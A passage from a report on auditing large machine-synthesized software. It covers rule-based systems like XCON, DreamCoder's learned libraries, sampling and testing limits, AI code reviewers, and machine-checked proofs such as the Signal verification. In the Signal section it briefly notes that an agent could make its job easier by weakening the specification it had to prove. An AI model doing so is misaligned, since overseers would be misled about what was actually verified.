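The way rules interact explains much of this. A function names the other functions it calls, so a reader can follow the calls. A rule in a system like XCON runs when the stored description of the order matches its condition, and it alters that description, which may enable or block other rules. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot, and another puts a network card in slot 1, the only slot it fits. Both rules are sensible, and neither mentions the other. But if the disk rule runs first, it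 takes slot 1 and the network card can't be installed.

XCON's original 772 rules formed about 298,000 pairs that might conflict like this, and its later 6,200 rules formed about 19.2 million. A maintainer adding a rule had to work out which others it would affect. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the same problem for maintainers new to their system's rules.

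Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They say that large rule-based systems are hard to understand and modify mainly because nobody has clearly specified what each rule is for. This is close to Naur's complaint about program text. GUIDON, a tutoring program built on the rules of the medical expert system MYCIN, had a related problem. It couldn't give students reasons for the rules because the rules didn't record how the ideas in them fitted together.

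DEC responded by developing RIME, a new rule-based language and method, and began rewriting XCON in it. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the project divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. The 1987 assessment covered only the new version's potential, because DEC was still writing it. Bachant (1988) wrote in *RIME* that XCON ran every day and performed well, but that people's understanding of its task "appears incomplete" when they tried to plan a tool for collecting its rules.

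XCON is an imperfect test of the argument. DEC's products kept changing, which would have made any software hard to maintain, and 1980s rule languages gave maintainers little help with structuring the rules. On the other hand, people wrote XCON's rules and could ask each other about them, which may be impossible with a synthesized system. XCON was also much smaller than this report's million-line example.

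A better design seems to help a great deal. Wright and colleagues built a similar system, PROSE, for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They wrote its product knowledge as descriptions of the equipment, in a language that automatically detected contradictions. Product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help, and often corrected mistakes when inspecting them. This is the builders' own account, and they don't compare the two systems' sizes. But it suggests that XCON's trouble came from how its rules depended on each other, which someone reading them one at a time wouldn't see.

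### Sorting with a learned library

A synthesized system could also organise itself by turning patterns that recur in its programs into shared functions. This is called library learning, and DreamCoder is the best-known example. DreamCoder receives tasks as examples of inputs and outputs. It repeatedly searches for programs that solve the tasks, adds the most useful fragments they share to a library, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. It built a library of about 20 functions from 109 tasks involving lists of numbers.

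One task was to sort a list. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, then its *n*th largest, and finally to sort. Here is a Python version of the same idea, with names added for human readers:

```python
def keep(items, test):
    return [x for x in items if test(x)]

def maximum(items):
    return keep(items, lambda x: keep(items, lambda y: y > x) == [])[0]

def nth_largest(items, n):
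    return maximum(keep(items, lambda x:
        len(keep(items, lambda y: y >= x)) >= n))

def sort(items):
    return [nth_largest(items, n + 1) for n in range(len(items))]
```

Someone who knows what `nth_largest` does can understand `sort` almost at once. Given 7, 3 and 5, it takes the largest number, then the second largest, then the third, and returns 7, 5, 3. Without the three helper functions, the same routine looks like this:

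```python
def f(a):
    return [[x for x in [z for z in a
                         if len([y for y in a if y >= z]) >= n + 1]
             if [w for w in [z for z in a
                             if len([y for y in a if y >= z]) >= n + 1]
                 if w > x] == []][0]
            for n in range(len(a))]
```

Both versions return the same answers, and a programmer could trace either. But a reader of the expanded version has to work out that the repeated inner part finds candidates for the *n*th largest number and that the rest picks the largest candidate. The difference is greater in DreamCoder's own language, where Ellis and colleagues report that its solution took five function calls with the learned library and 32 without it. They call the long version cryptic and estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

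But the five calls are quick to read only for someone who has already learned the functions. If a function takes five minutes to learn and then saves two minutes each time a reader meets it, she comes out ahead only at the third encounter. A maintainer who works with the library every day will soon be far ahead, while an auditor who meets most functions once may be better off with the longer text.

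If the auditor trusts the names without reading the definitions, she has to guess what "second largest" means for the list 5, 5, 3. If it means 5, `sort` returns 5, 5, 3. If it means 3, because the two fives count as one, there is no third largest number and `sort` fails. To find out, she has to read `nth_largest`, which uses `maximum` and `keep`, and `maximum` also uses `keep`. Changing `keep` may also change the behavior of every function that depends on it.

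Ellis and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a computer. The difficulty of searching for a program grows roughly as the number of functions available at each step, raised to the power of the program's length. Ten functions and 32 steps give 10<sup>32</sup> possibilities, while thirty functions and five steps give only about 24 million. A library adds functions to choose from but makes programs shorter, which usually makes a computer's search easier overall. People, however, have to study and remember each new function.

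Libraries with more layers also tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). If that holds for larger systems, their designers will have a reason to let the layers build up, even though each layer adds definitions that a reader may need.

DreamCoder chooses its functions by how much they shorten the library and the programs together. This doesn't guarantee that the functions will be meaningful to people, but many of them were. Starting from basic operations on lists and numbers, it learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and in doing so invented vector addition and a general form of the inverse square law. But Ellis and colleagues judged this by inspecting the library themselves, and they recognised ideas that physicists had already named. A function that shortened a thousand programs but matched nothing a reader already knew would help her much less.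 *LILO* (2023) documents the code as well as compressing it, to make libraries easier to interpret.

### What researchers have measured

Recent work on library learning has measured people's preferences and habits more than their understanding of machine-made libraries. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), four people compared pairs of rewritten programs and their libraries for 19 programming-contest problems. Their preferences agreed best with a measure that favours the shortest total description of the library and programs. This result is mildly encouraging for systems like DreamCoder, but the study has the same weakness as readability ratings, because nobody had to change the code or predict what it would do.

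Other researchers study how people build their own libraries. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) compares the helper functions that people and models create, including their number and how much they shorten solutions. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) points out that most library-learning programs solve all their tasks repeatedly to find the best library, whereas people rarely meet the same task many times and don't know what will come next. A machine's library may therefore contain functions whose value is clear only to someone who has seen all the tasks, which would be another obstacle for a reader.

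Studies with people are expensive, so researchers look for substitutes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how long a policy takes to run and how much memory it uses. These may be fair ways to compare similar programs, but the square-root function with the mysterious constant would score very well because it is fast and tiny, even though it is hard to understand.

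Bashir and colleagues propose a cleverer substitute, in which one language model explains a program in plain words without describing it line by line. A second model, which sees only the explanation, tries to rebuild the program, and the score depends on how similarly the two programs behave. Scores fell when the researchers used deliberately obscure versions of C programs or padded game-playing policies with useless lines.

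They used GPT-4. A newer model could probably explain much more obscure code, so scores would rise even if the code were no easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues warn that a program may be clear to a language model but unclear to its intended readers, and say studies with people should remain the gold standard. Three years later, *Scheduling That Speaks* still left such studies to future work.

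A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give programmers the same synthesized system with a shallow library, a deep one or none, let them study it for a few days, and then ask them to predict its behaviour and make a change. The results would also show how many times a library function must be used before it saves more effort than it takes to learn.

### What people can do with code they don't understand

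Supporters of synthesis can give up premise 3 and still keep much of what they wanted. Probably nobody understands all of Unity, a widely used game engine, or RenderMan, the software Pixar uses to turn its models into images. Their developers still find faults and add features, because people can answer particular questions about code without understanding all of it.

Suppose an auditor wants to know when a million-line system can send money. She can search for every call to the function that makes payments. If there are 40 calls and she reads 50 lines around each, she reads 2,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, that takes ten hours, while reading the whole system would take 5,000. The search gives her a place to start, though she may need to read further to understand some of the calls.

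She can also run a part by itself. `nth_largest([5, 5, 3], 2)` returns 5, so she learns how the function handles ties without reading any definitions. She can disable a function and see which tests fail, or replace it with one she trusts. People can even prove that some properties of the code hold for every possible input.

People can run and alter neural networks too, and researchers can learn something about what their parts do. But a network's weights aren't divided into functions with stated inputs and outputs, so it is harder to know which part to run or what else a change will affect. Code's division into functions remains an advantage even when the system is too large for anyone to read.

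How much of the advantage remains depends on how the system is built. A search for calls to the payment function will miss one if the program builds the function's name while it runs. In a rule base like XCON's, rules affect each other without calling each other, so a search for calls won't find these interactions. A program could also be a 20-line loop that looks up its decisions in a table of a million learned numbers. An auditor could read all of that code and still have to interpret the numbers, as with a neural network's weights.

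## What can an audit establish without reading every line?

An auditor who calls a system safe could mean several things, and each needs different evidence. She may mean only that she looked for flaws and has none left to report. She may mean that at most a certain share of the functions are faulty, or that the system fails less than once in a given number of hours. Or she may mean that it has one specific property, such as preventing students from seeing each other's marks.

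A finding of no known flaws depends entirely on how well somebody looked. Quarkslab rated PHP's code positively in 2024, when the code contained a 12-year-old flaw. An upper limit on the fault rate covers code that nobody looked at, but it doesn't show where the remaining faults are. A proof can show that a named property holds for every possible run, but it doesn't establish any other property. For instance, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, but those libraries could still give wrong answers in ways the proofs don't cover.

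People easily mistake finding bugs in a program for establishing that it is correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a model can find many real bugs without settling whether the program is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point holds for any method of finding bugs.

### Reading the riskiest parts

An auditor who reads 200 lines an hour can read a tenth of a million-line system in 500 hours. She would start with the code that handles money, passwords or input from strangers, because faults there do the most harm. If she finds nothing, she can say that she knows of no flaw in those parts.

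An auditor who can't read every line has to rank the parts of the code before she has read them, and her choice of what to read is only as good as that ranking. She goes by names, comments and past faults, so she may skip a helper function with a dull name that decides which customers the payment code treats as approved. Even with a good ranking, she may miss a flaw. Axiom, a formal verification company, describes one in Orchard, part of the cryptocurrency Zcash, that survived four years of testing and audits. A security researcher found it in a targeted review using one of Anthropic's models.

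The auditor can test her ranking by also reading some functions chosen at random from the code she considered safe. If several of them have serious faults, she has ranked the code badly.

### What a random sample can support

Suppose the system has 10,000 functions. The auditor picks 300 at random, and her reviewers find no faults in them. If 1% of all the functions were faulty, each pick would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 300 were sound would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the functions are faulty, though that could still mean about 100 of them.

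This assumes that reviewers notice every fault in front of them. If they catch only half, a system in which 2% of functions are faulty looks to them like one with 1%, so the limit doubles to about 2%, or 200 functions. The table gives the limits for samples in which reviewers find no faults:

| Functions read | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Limit if reviewers catch every fault | If they catch half | If they catch one in ten |
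|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 150 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

The last column is plausible. In the experiment with private data in a log, only 3% of reviewers without special instructions found the fault. At that rate, finding no faults in 300 functions would only show that fewer than about a third of the functions have a fault of this kind. The auditor could estimate her reviewers' detection rate by planting faults in the sample, but only for the kinds of fault she had thought of.

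Sampling provides very little evidence about a single catastrophic fault. Suppose one function in the 10,000 would let an attacker empty every account. Even perfect reviewers reading a sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of finding it, they would need to read 9,500 functions. The limit also gives the same weight to that function as to one that misaligns a heading. Some faults don't belong to any one function, as when two pieces of code that are each correct alone erase each other's deposits.

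A sample is better suited to claims about general quality. It can show that a supplier's code is much worse than promised, or that one module needs more attention than another.

### How much testing can show

The same calculation applies to testing a program by running it. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all get correct answers, then with 95% confidence fewer than one request in 1,000 fails. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million requests, all answered correctly. The requests have to resemble real use, and someone or something has to judge whether each answer is right.

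In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would have to wait to see aircraft control software fail if the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average. With ten copies they would wait 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years.

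The method still fails when bugs are fixed as they are found. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one program's failure rates after successive repairs. By that trend, the program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims.

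Testing is more feasible for software that receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and testers could try ten a second, the testing time would fall to 1.3 years. Computers are also much cheaper than in 1993, and running a million copies at once would cut the time in the aircraft example to 14 months, provided that the software can run without the aircraft. But more computers don't help testers decide which answers are right or which situations the aircraft will encounter.

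Most software doesn't need to be this reliable. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten copies running at once can complete in less than two weeks. Strictly, though, the result applies only to the version they tested. The OpenAI team that built a million-line system merged about 14 changes per working day, so it would have merged more than 100 changes before such a test ended.

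Random tests also provide little evidence about how a program handles attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. Heartbleed was triggered by messages that gave a false length for their contents. Ordinary traffic gives the correct length, so a test based on it could have run for years without triggering the bug.

### Tools and boundaries

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can cover a million lines far faster than a person and check, for example, that no user's input goes straight into a database command. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no tool can give correct answers about the behavior of every program. Any tool that tries must therefore sometimes raise false alarms, miss real faults or give up.

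An auditor needs to know whether her tool can miss violations. If it never misses one, though it may raise false alarms, a clean result means that the named property holds. If it only looks for familiar bad patterns, a clean result means only that it found none of them. No tool can flag a holiday with a negative number of days as an error unless someone has specified that rule.

Enforced boundaries reduce how much an auditor has to read. Suppose the bank requires a key for payments, only one module of 5,000 lines has that key, and the operating system stops the other modules from reading the key. The auditor can read that module in 25 hours. If the key is nowhere else, she can say that no other module can send money directly. This conclusion is stronger than one based on searching the code for calls to the payment function, because a search can miss some calls.

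But other modules can still call the payments module. If the refunds module passes it the wrong customer, the payments module will pay that customer unless it has its own way of checking. The auditor has narrowed down how money can leave the system but hasn't shown that every payment is correct.

### What AI reviewers find

AI models can read a million lines of code even when people can't. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product that sends a team of agents to each pull request to look for bugs, check their findings and rank them by severity. After Anthropic began using it, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing the 1,500 pull requests in OpenAI's experiment would cost $22,500 to $37,500, much less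 than paying engineers for 5,000 hours of reading.

These figures come from the company that sells the reviewer, and they describe the comments it made rather than the faults it missed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more useful number. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. This is a good result, since its engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the automated reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

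The amount of code also matters. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the rate of incident-causing bugs per line had stayed the same, catching a third of those bugs would still leave more than five times as many as before. Nobody has published the actual rate, which may well have changed.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each known to have introduced a particular defect. The best two found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that chose a reviewer for its useful comments could therefore end up with one that misses nearly all defects.

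The test may understate what AI reviewers can do. The models tested were no longer the strongest available, and a reviewer that reported a different real bug got no credit for detecting a defect. The best two systems also found nearly half of the most severe defects. But a model had first removed defects it classified as impossible to spot from the code, which made the test easier.

As *The End of Code Review* points out, agents have an advantage over human reviewers because they can consider a whole file, its tests and its history together, then write a fix and run it. The AI audits of PHP also demonstrated a danger that human experts had only suspected. But when an agent reports no flaws, that shows only that it found none. To claim more, the auditor would have to measure how often the agent misses the kinds of faults that matter in her system.

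### Mistakes that writers and reviewers share

If agents both write and review the code, they may misunderstand it in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. For example, the code for the shop's discount looks sensible until the reviewer reads which customers should get the discount.

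*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often programs written by coding agents fail on the same input. It repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, agents using models from several companies wrote the program in three languages, and 48 versions passed a first set of tests. When these versions were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

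Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. A program with this mistake will wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

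Taking a majority vote among three versions still reduced the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very bad version, which the other two in a group could usually outvote. Voting fails when two of the three versions share a mistake.

Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. The reviewer also has to be good enough to fix more programs than it breaks. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review and rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that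 passed rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 repaired three programs and broke 13. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it repaired three and broke three.

Testing can't establish, to the standard an aircraft needs, that two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once in ten million hours. Someone could test them for 100 years and most likely never see them fail together.

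### Tools built for one audit

Agents can also help human auditors by building tools before anyone starts to read. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security company Trail of Bits did this for Miden, software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. Miden's core library is written in a new assembly language whose instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack of values without naming them. To know which two numbers an "add" uses, a reader has to keep track of everything the program has put on the stack so far. People did badly at this kind of task in the tracing experiments.

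Almost no tools existed for this language. In the six months before the code was ready, the auditors had agents build an extension for their code editor, a static analysis tool, a formal model of how Miden runs programs, and a decompiler, which translates the code into a more familiar notation. The tools helped them find an input that Miden accepted without checking. The missing check would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The formal model also led to 95 machine-checked proofs about the library.

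A decompiler that makes mistakes could be worse than none, because auditors would be reading code that differs from the real program. Dahlgren's team therefore had it translate only a well-defined part of the language. Claude wrote the decompiler and Codex reviewed it. After each new feature, agents compared translations of randomly chosen procedures with the originals, and the team turned every mistake they found into a test. Agents did much of this checking, so they could have missed a shared mistake. But unlike a model asked to explain each procedure, a decompiler normally gives the same output for the same input, so auditors can test it, and fixing a mistake once fixes it in every translation.

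This is a security company's account of its own work, on a library far smaller than a million lines. The approach should still suit larger systems, since the effort a tool requires doesn't grow much with the amount of code it examines. For example, an agent could write a checker for the shop that reports every function that lists customers without skipping the deleted ones. People would then have to understand one rule and one checker instead of reading hundreds of functions.

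### Whether people should read every line

Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line that a model generated. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he argues that most code doesn't need this, as long as every change gets some review and a person takes responsibility for shipping it. He argues that how much code a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check that code and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. By that standard, a team could leave the layout of a web page to agents, since someone can restore the old version in minutes, but it should be far more careful with software that sets drug doses. Osmani says he isn't neutral, since he helps build a tool that writes code.

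His test is more useful than a rule about lines because it accounts for how much harm a fault can do, but people need to understand a system fairly well to apply it. Debian could restore the two lines it had removed from OpenSSL, but it couldn't recall the weak keys people had already made. A failure also takes longer to undo when nobody knows how the system works, so cognitive debt raises the second of Osmani's costs.

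Storey distinguishes handing a defined task to a tool, such as a spell-checker, from accepting a model's output with minimal scrutiny, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. She reports that they found surrender makes people more confident even when the model is wrong. Their finding adds to her worry that AI-written explanations can replace understanding.

In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several researchers said they relied on a language model's explanations to verify the code it wrote. One asked the model what an unfamiliar function did and thought, "Oh, okay, that makes sense." Another sometimes asked the model what it had changed instead of looking at the changes.

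Osmani and Storey disagree less than they seem to. Osmani cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few review comments are about defects, and concludes that having machines do the reviewing solves less than it seems to. Storey suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, and she doesn't ask anyone to read every line. Osmani seems right that reading everything is a poor use of people's time. But his argument doesn't support teams that stop reading and put nothing in its place, and the practitioners who had "started to give up" on reading large changes suggest that this temptation is common.

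### Checking an explanation

An auditor can test each claim in a model's explanation of code. If the explanation describes a function as sorting numbers from smallest to largest, she can run the function on 7, 3 and 5. She can also change the code and ask for a new explanation. If she replaces `>` with `<` in the sorting function, the new explanation should describe a sort from largest to smallest.

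*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, 2026) reports 624 tests of this second kind. GPT-4 described the altered behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time for single functions, but only 17.3% for programs that run several tasks at once. It often described what the algorithm was meant to do instead of what the altered code did, much like a person who sees a swap in a loop and reads no further. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably score much higher. The auditor can check by running the same test with the model she uses on the code she is auditing.

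Letting the model check itself is riskier. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a method in which a model explains several variants of a faulty program, some equivalent to it and some not, then decides which explanations fit the original. This can expose a contradiction, but a model that consistently misunderstands the program may pass. Asking for more detail isn't a reliable fix either. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can lead models to criticise correct code and defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations.

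The same sampling calculation works for explanations. If an agent has made 10,000 claims about a system and the auditor checks 300 at random and finds them all true, probably fewer than about 1% of the claims are false. But she can check only some claims by running a function a few times. A claim that nothing else in the system can change a customer's balance would be wrong if there were one exception anywhere, so she needs evidence that covers every line and every possible run.

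## Can machine-checked proof stand in for understanding the code?

A computer can sometimes check every possible run of a function that nobody understands. The square-root function with the mysterious constant takes a 32-bit number, so it has only about 2.1 billion ordinary positive inputs. A computer can try them all in minutes and confirm that the answer is never off by more than 0.18%. A game programmer could then rely on the function without knowing why the constant works.

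Checking every input soon becomes impractical. A function that takes two such numbers has about 4.5 quintillion possible pairs, and checking them at a billion pairs a second would take about 144 years. A function that takes a list of any length has infinitely many possible inputs. Programs like these need a proof instead. Formal verification means stating mathematically what a program must do, then proving that it does so for every input the statement covers.

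### From a specification to a checked proof

The specification for the sorting function from earlier has two parts. When the function finishes, the list must be in order, smallest first, and it must contain the same items as before. The second part is easy to forget, but without it, a function that replaced every item with 0 would pass, because a list of zeros is in order.

Most specifications also have preconditions, which must be true when the function starts. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verification as covering all inputs that satisfy them. For the sorting function, `n` has to be the real length of the list. If the list has three items and `n` is 5, the function will read and perhaps overwrite memory outside the list, a mistake much like Heartbleed. The proof doesn't cover calls that break the precondition, so somebody also has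 to prove that there are none.

A model of the machine comes next and defines mathematically what each instruction does. For example, it would include the rule that `a[j] = a[j + 1]` copies one item and leaves everything else unchanged.

The easy half of the proof is that the items stay the same, because the function changes the list only by swapping two items. For the order, suppose that the last `i` places hold the `i` largest items in order. The next pass moves the largest remaining item to the place just before them, so the last `i + 1` places are now correct. The assumption holds at the start, when `i` is 0. After `n - 1` passes only one item is left, and it must be the smallest. The argument covers lists of every length and doesn't require running the function on any of them.

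Finally, a small program checks the proof. Somebody has to break the argument into steps so simple that the program can compare each one with a fixed set of rules. Leo de Moura launched Lean, a language for such proofs, in 2013 to check software, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*. Lean's checking program is called the kernel. To prove that 3 is odd, for instance, one can supply a number whose double plus one is 3. The kernel accepts 1. If someone supplies 2, the kernel gets 5 and rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model supplied the number.

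A proof attempt would have caught the discount fault that 54 of the 106 reviewers missed. If the specification requires the discount at levels 2 to 4 and the code applies it only above 2 and below 5, the proof fails because the code gives no discount at level 2.

### What people still have to trust

If the proof checker's kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it. But people do have to understand the specification and the model of the machine, and they have to trust the kernel. These three things make up the trusted base. The kernel will reject a proof that contains a mistake, but a mistake in the trusted base can lead it to accept a valid proof of the wrong thing.

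Some mistakes in a specification are easier to notice than others. If "in order" is defined to mean that each item is smaller than the next, nobody can prove the sorting function correct, because it fails on a list with two fives, and someone will investigate. If the specification demands too little of the output, the proof succeeds and nothing draws attention to the gap. For preconditions, demanding too much is the mistake that is harder to notice. If no input can meet them, the kernel will accept a proof that any function is correct.

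Even a clear and true theorem may guarantee less than it seems to. A general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Most people can understand that theorem in a minute, but on its own it would also be true of two functions that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing.

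Another risk is that the proof covers a copy of the program rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model restate one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 pull requests fixing faults. But a theorem about the restated version applies to the original program only if the two behave alike. Tolmach and Klaus think that AI has made proofs easy to produce, so the hard part of verification is now writing specifications and models. The history of verified software mostly supports this view.

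In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 faults in C compilers by testing them with random programs. CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, was the only compiler whose then-current version they couldn't get to produce wrong code, despite using about six years of processor time. The few faults they had found in it earlier were in parts the proof didn't cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems. The faults came from assumptions underlying the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. An auditor of a verified system should therefore probably focus on the proof's assumptions and on the boundaries with unverified code.

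### Signal's encryption

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example so far. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal and other apps. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 the agents wrote. The trusted lines contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, the instruction set of many phone processors.

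At 200 lines an hour, someone could read the trusted lines in 130 hours. Reading the proof would take 32,500 hours, or about 18 person-years. The real gap is probably smaller, because 200 lines an hour is a rate for ordinary programs and formal definitions are likely to take longer to read.

The one-sentence summary of the announcement *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the proof's length as "over three million lines". The body of the announcement, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), gives more than six million, in line with the paper. The summary may be left over from an earlier stage of the project.

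Researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that five people directed the agents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both helped with the specifications, and only Gemini agents wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if the kernel checked it against the approved specification. Otherwise, an agent could make its job easier by weakening what it had to prove.

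The agents also reviewed the finished work and flagged 1% of it for people to recheck. If that means 1% of 6.5 million lines, people would have 65,000 lines to read, which would take 325 hours, longer than reading the trusted lines. The kernel checks the proof whatever the agents flag, so a bad choice can do harm only by distracting people from a mistake in the trusted lines.

The team proved ten theorems about conversations between two people. Some cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key can't use it to read older messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again some time after an attacker has broken into a device. Others cover whether messages are confidential and come from their apparent sender.

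The proofs are of two kinds. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key, and checks whether an attacker could still get at the contents by combining and replaying messages. A computational proof more realistically treats the attacker as any program that runs in a reasonable time, and shows that the program has almost no chance of success if certain mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The only proof against a future attacker with a quantum computer is symbolic, and it covers only the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation.

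As a check, the team put two old faults back into test copies. One made Signal keep an insecure session, and the other broke a check on the other person's key. The agents proved that each faulty version violated one of the security theorems. This is good evidence about the specification as well as the agents, because the theorems were strong enough to rule out at least two mistakes that real programmers made.

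### What the Signal proofs leave out

The proofs are about the compiled program, so people don't have to trust the compiler. But that program was a small command-line tool built for the verification, with version 0.105.4 of libsignal inside it, totaling about 140,000 machine instructions. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the team left out: the Android and iPhone apps, group chats, use on several devices, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use. The proofs also assume the basic cryptographic building blocks are sound.

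Two of these gaps have caused trouble before. Debian's mistake was in key generation, so a proof that assumed good keys would have remained valid while attackers guessed them. A proof about what a function returns would also miss the password check that leaks through its timing. People can verify timing too, to some extent. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that the company had already verified one of the building blocks for "secret independence", meaning that secrets don't affect behavior such as which steps the program takes.

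The proofs don't cover WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol in its own software, and they don't automatically cover the next version of libsignal. Agents may be able to repair the proofs quickly after each change, but Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the project cost.

Other teams verify source code. Microsoft writes new cryptographic code for Windows in Rust and uses a tool called Aeneas to translate it into Lean. Signal Shot, a public project, plans to do the same for Signal. People have to trust the translator and the compiler, but the theorems are about code that programmers can read and change.

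### From twenty person-years to four weeks

Until recently, proofs of this kind took years. The classic example is the proof of seL4, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *Keel* (2026) describes the proof as showing that the kernel's C code "refines an abstract specification", meaning that the code can't do anything the specification doesn't allow.

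| | seL4 | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | About 140,000 machine instructions |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 6.5 million lines |
| Specification | 4,900 lines, plus a model of C | About 26,000 lines, including the model of the processor |
| Work by people | About 20 person-years | Five people for four weeks |

About nine of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and the four weeks may leave out the time it took to build AlphaProof Code, but the difference is still enormous. A smaller project suggests a more modest speedup. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, with help from Claude, took 27 working days to write 39,000 lines of proof about a safety check in the programming language Move. Without AI, he would have needed an estimated five or six months. He used older models than Google DeepMind did, and he still had to supply some of the proof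 strategies.

The seL4 team's verification found 144 defects in the C code that reading had not revealed, in addition to the 16 found through testing and ordinary use. But it took 20 person-years, or about 36,000 hours, while reading the 8,700 lines at 200 an hour would take about 44 hours. Few organisations would have put that much work into verifying any program, however important. The specification was also more than half as long as the code, so it saved little reading for people who wanted to know what the kernel did.

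### Do people understand specifications?

All of this depends on people reading a specification and noticing when it is wrong. Suppose a bank wants to be sure that it never makes a payment without approval, and someone writes this:

```
(not pay) until approve
```

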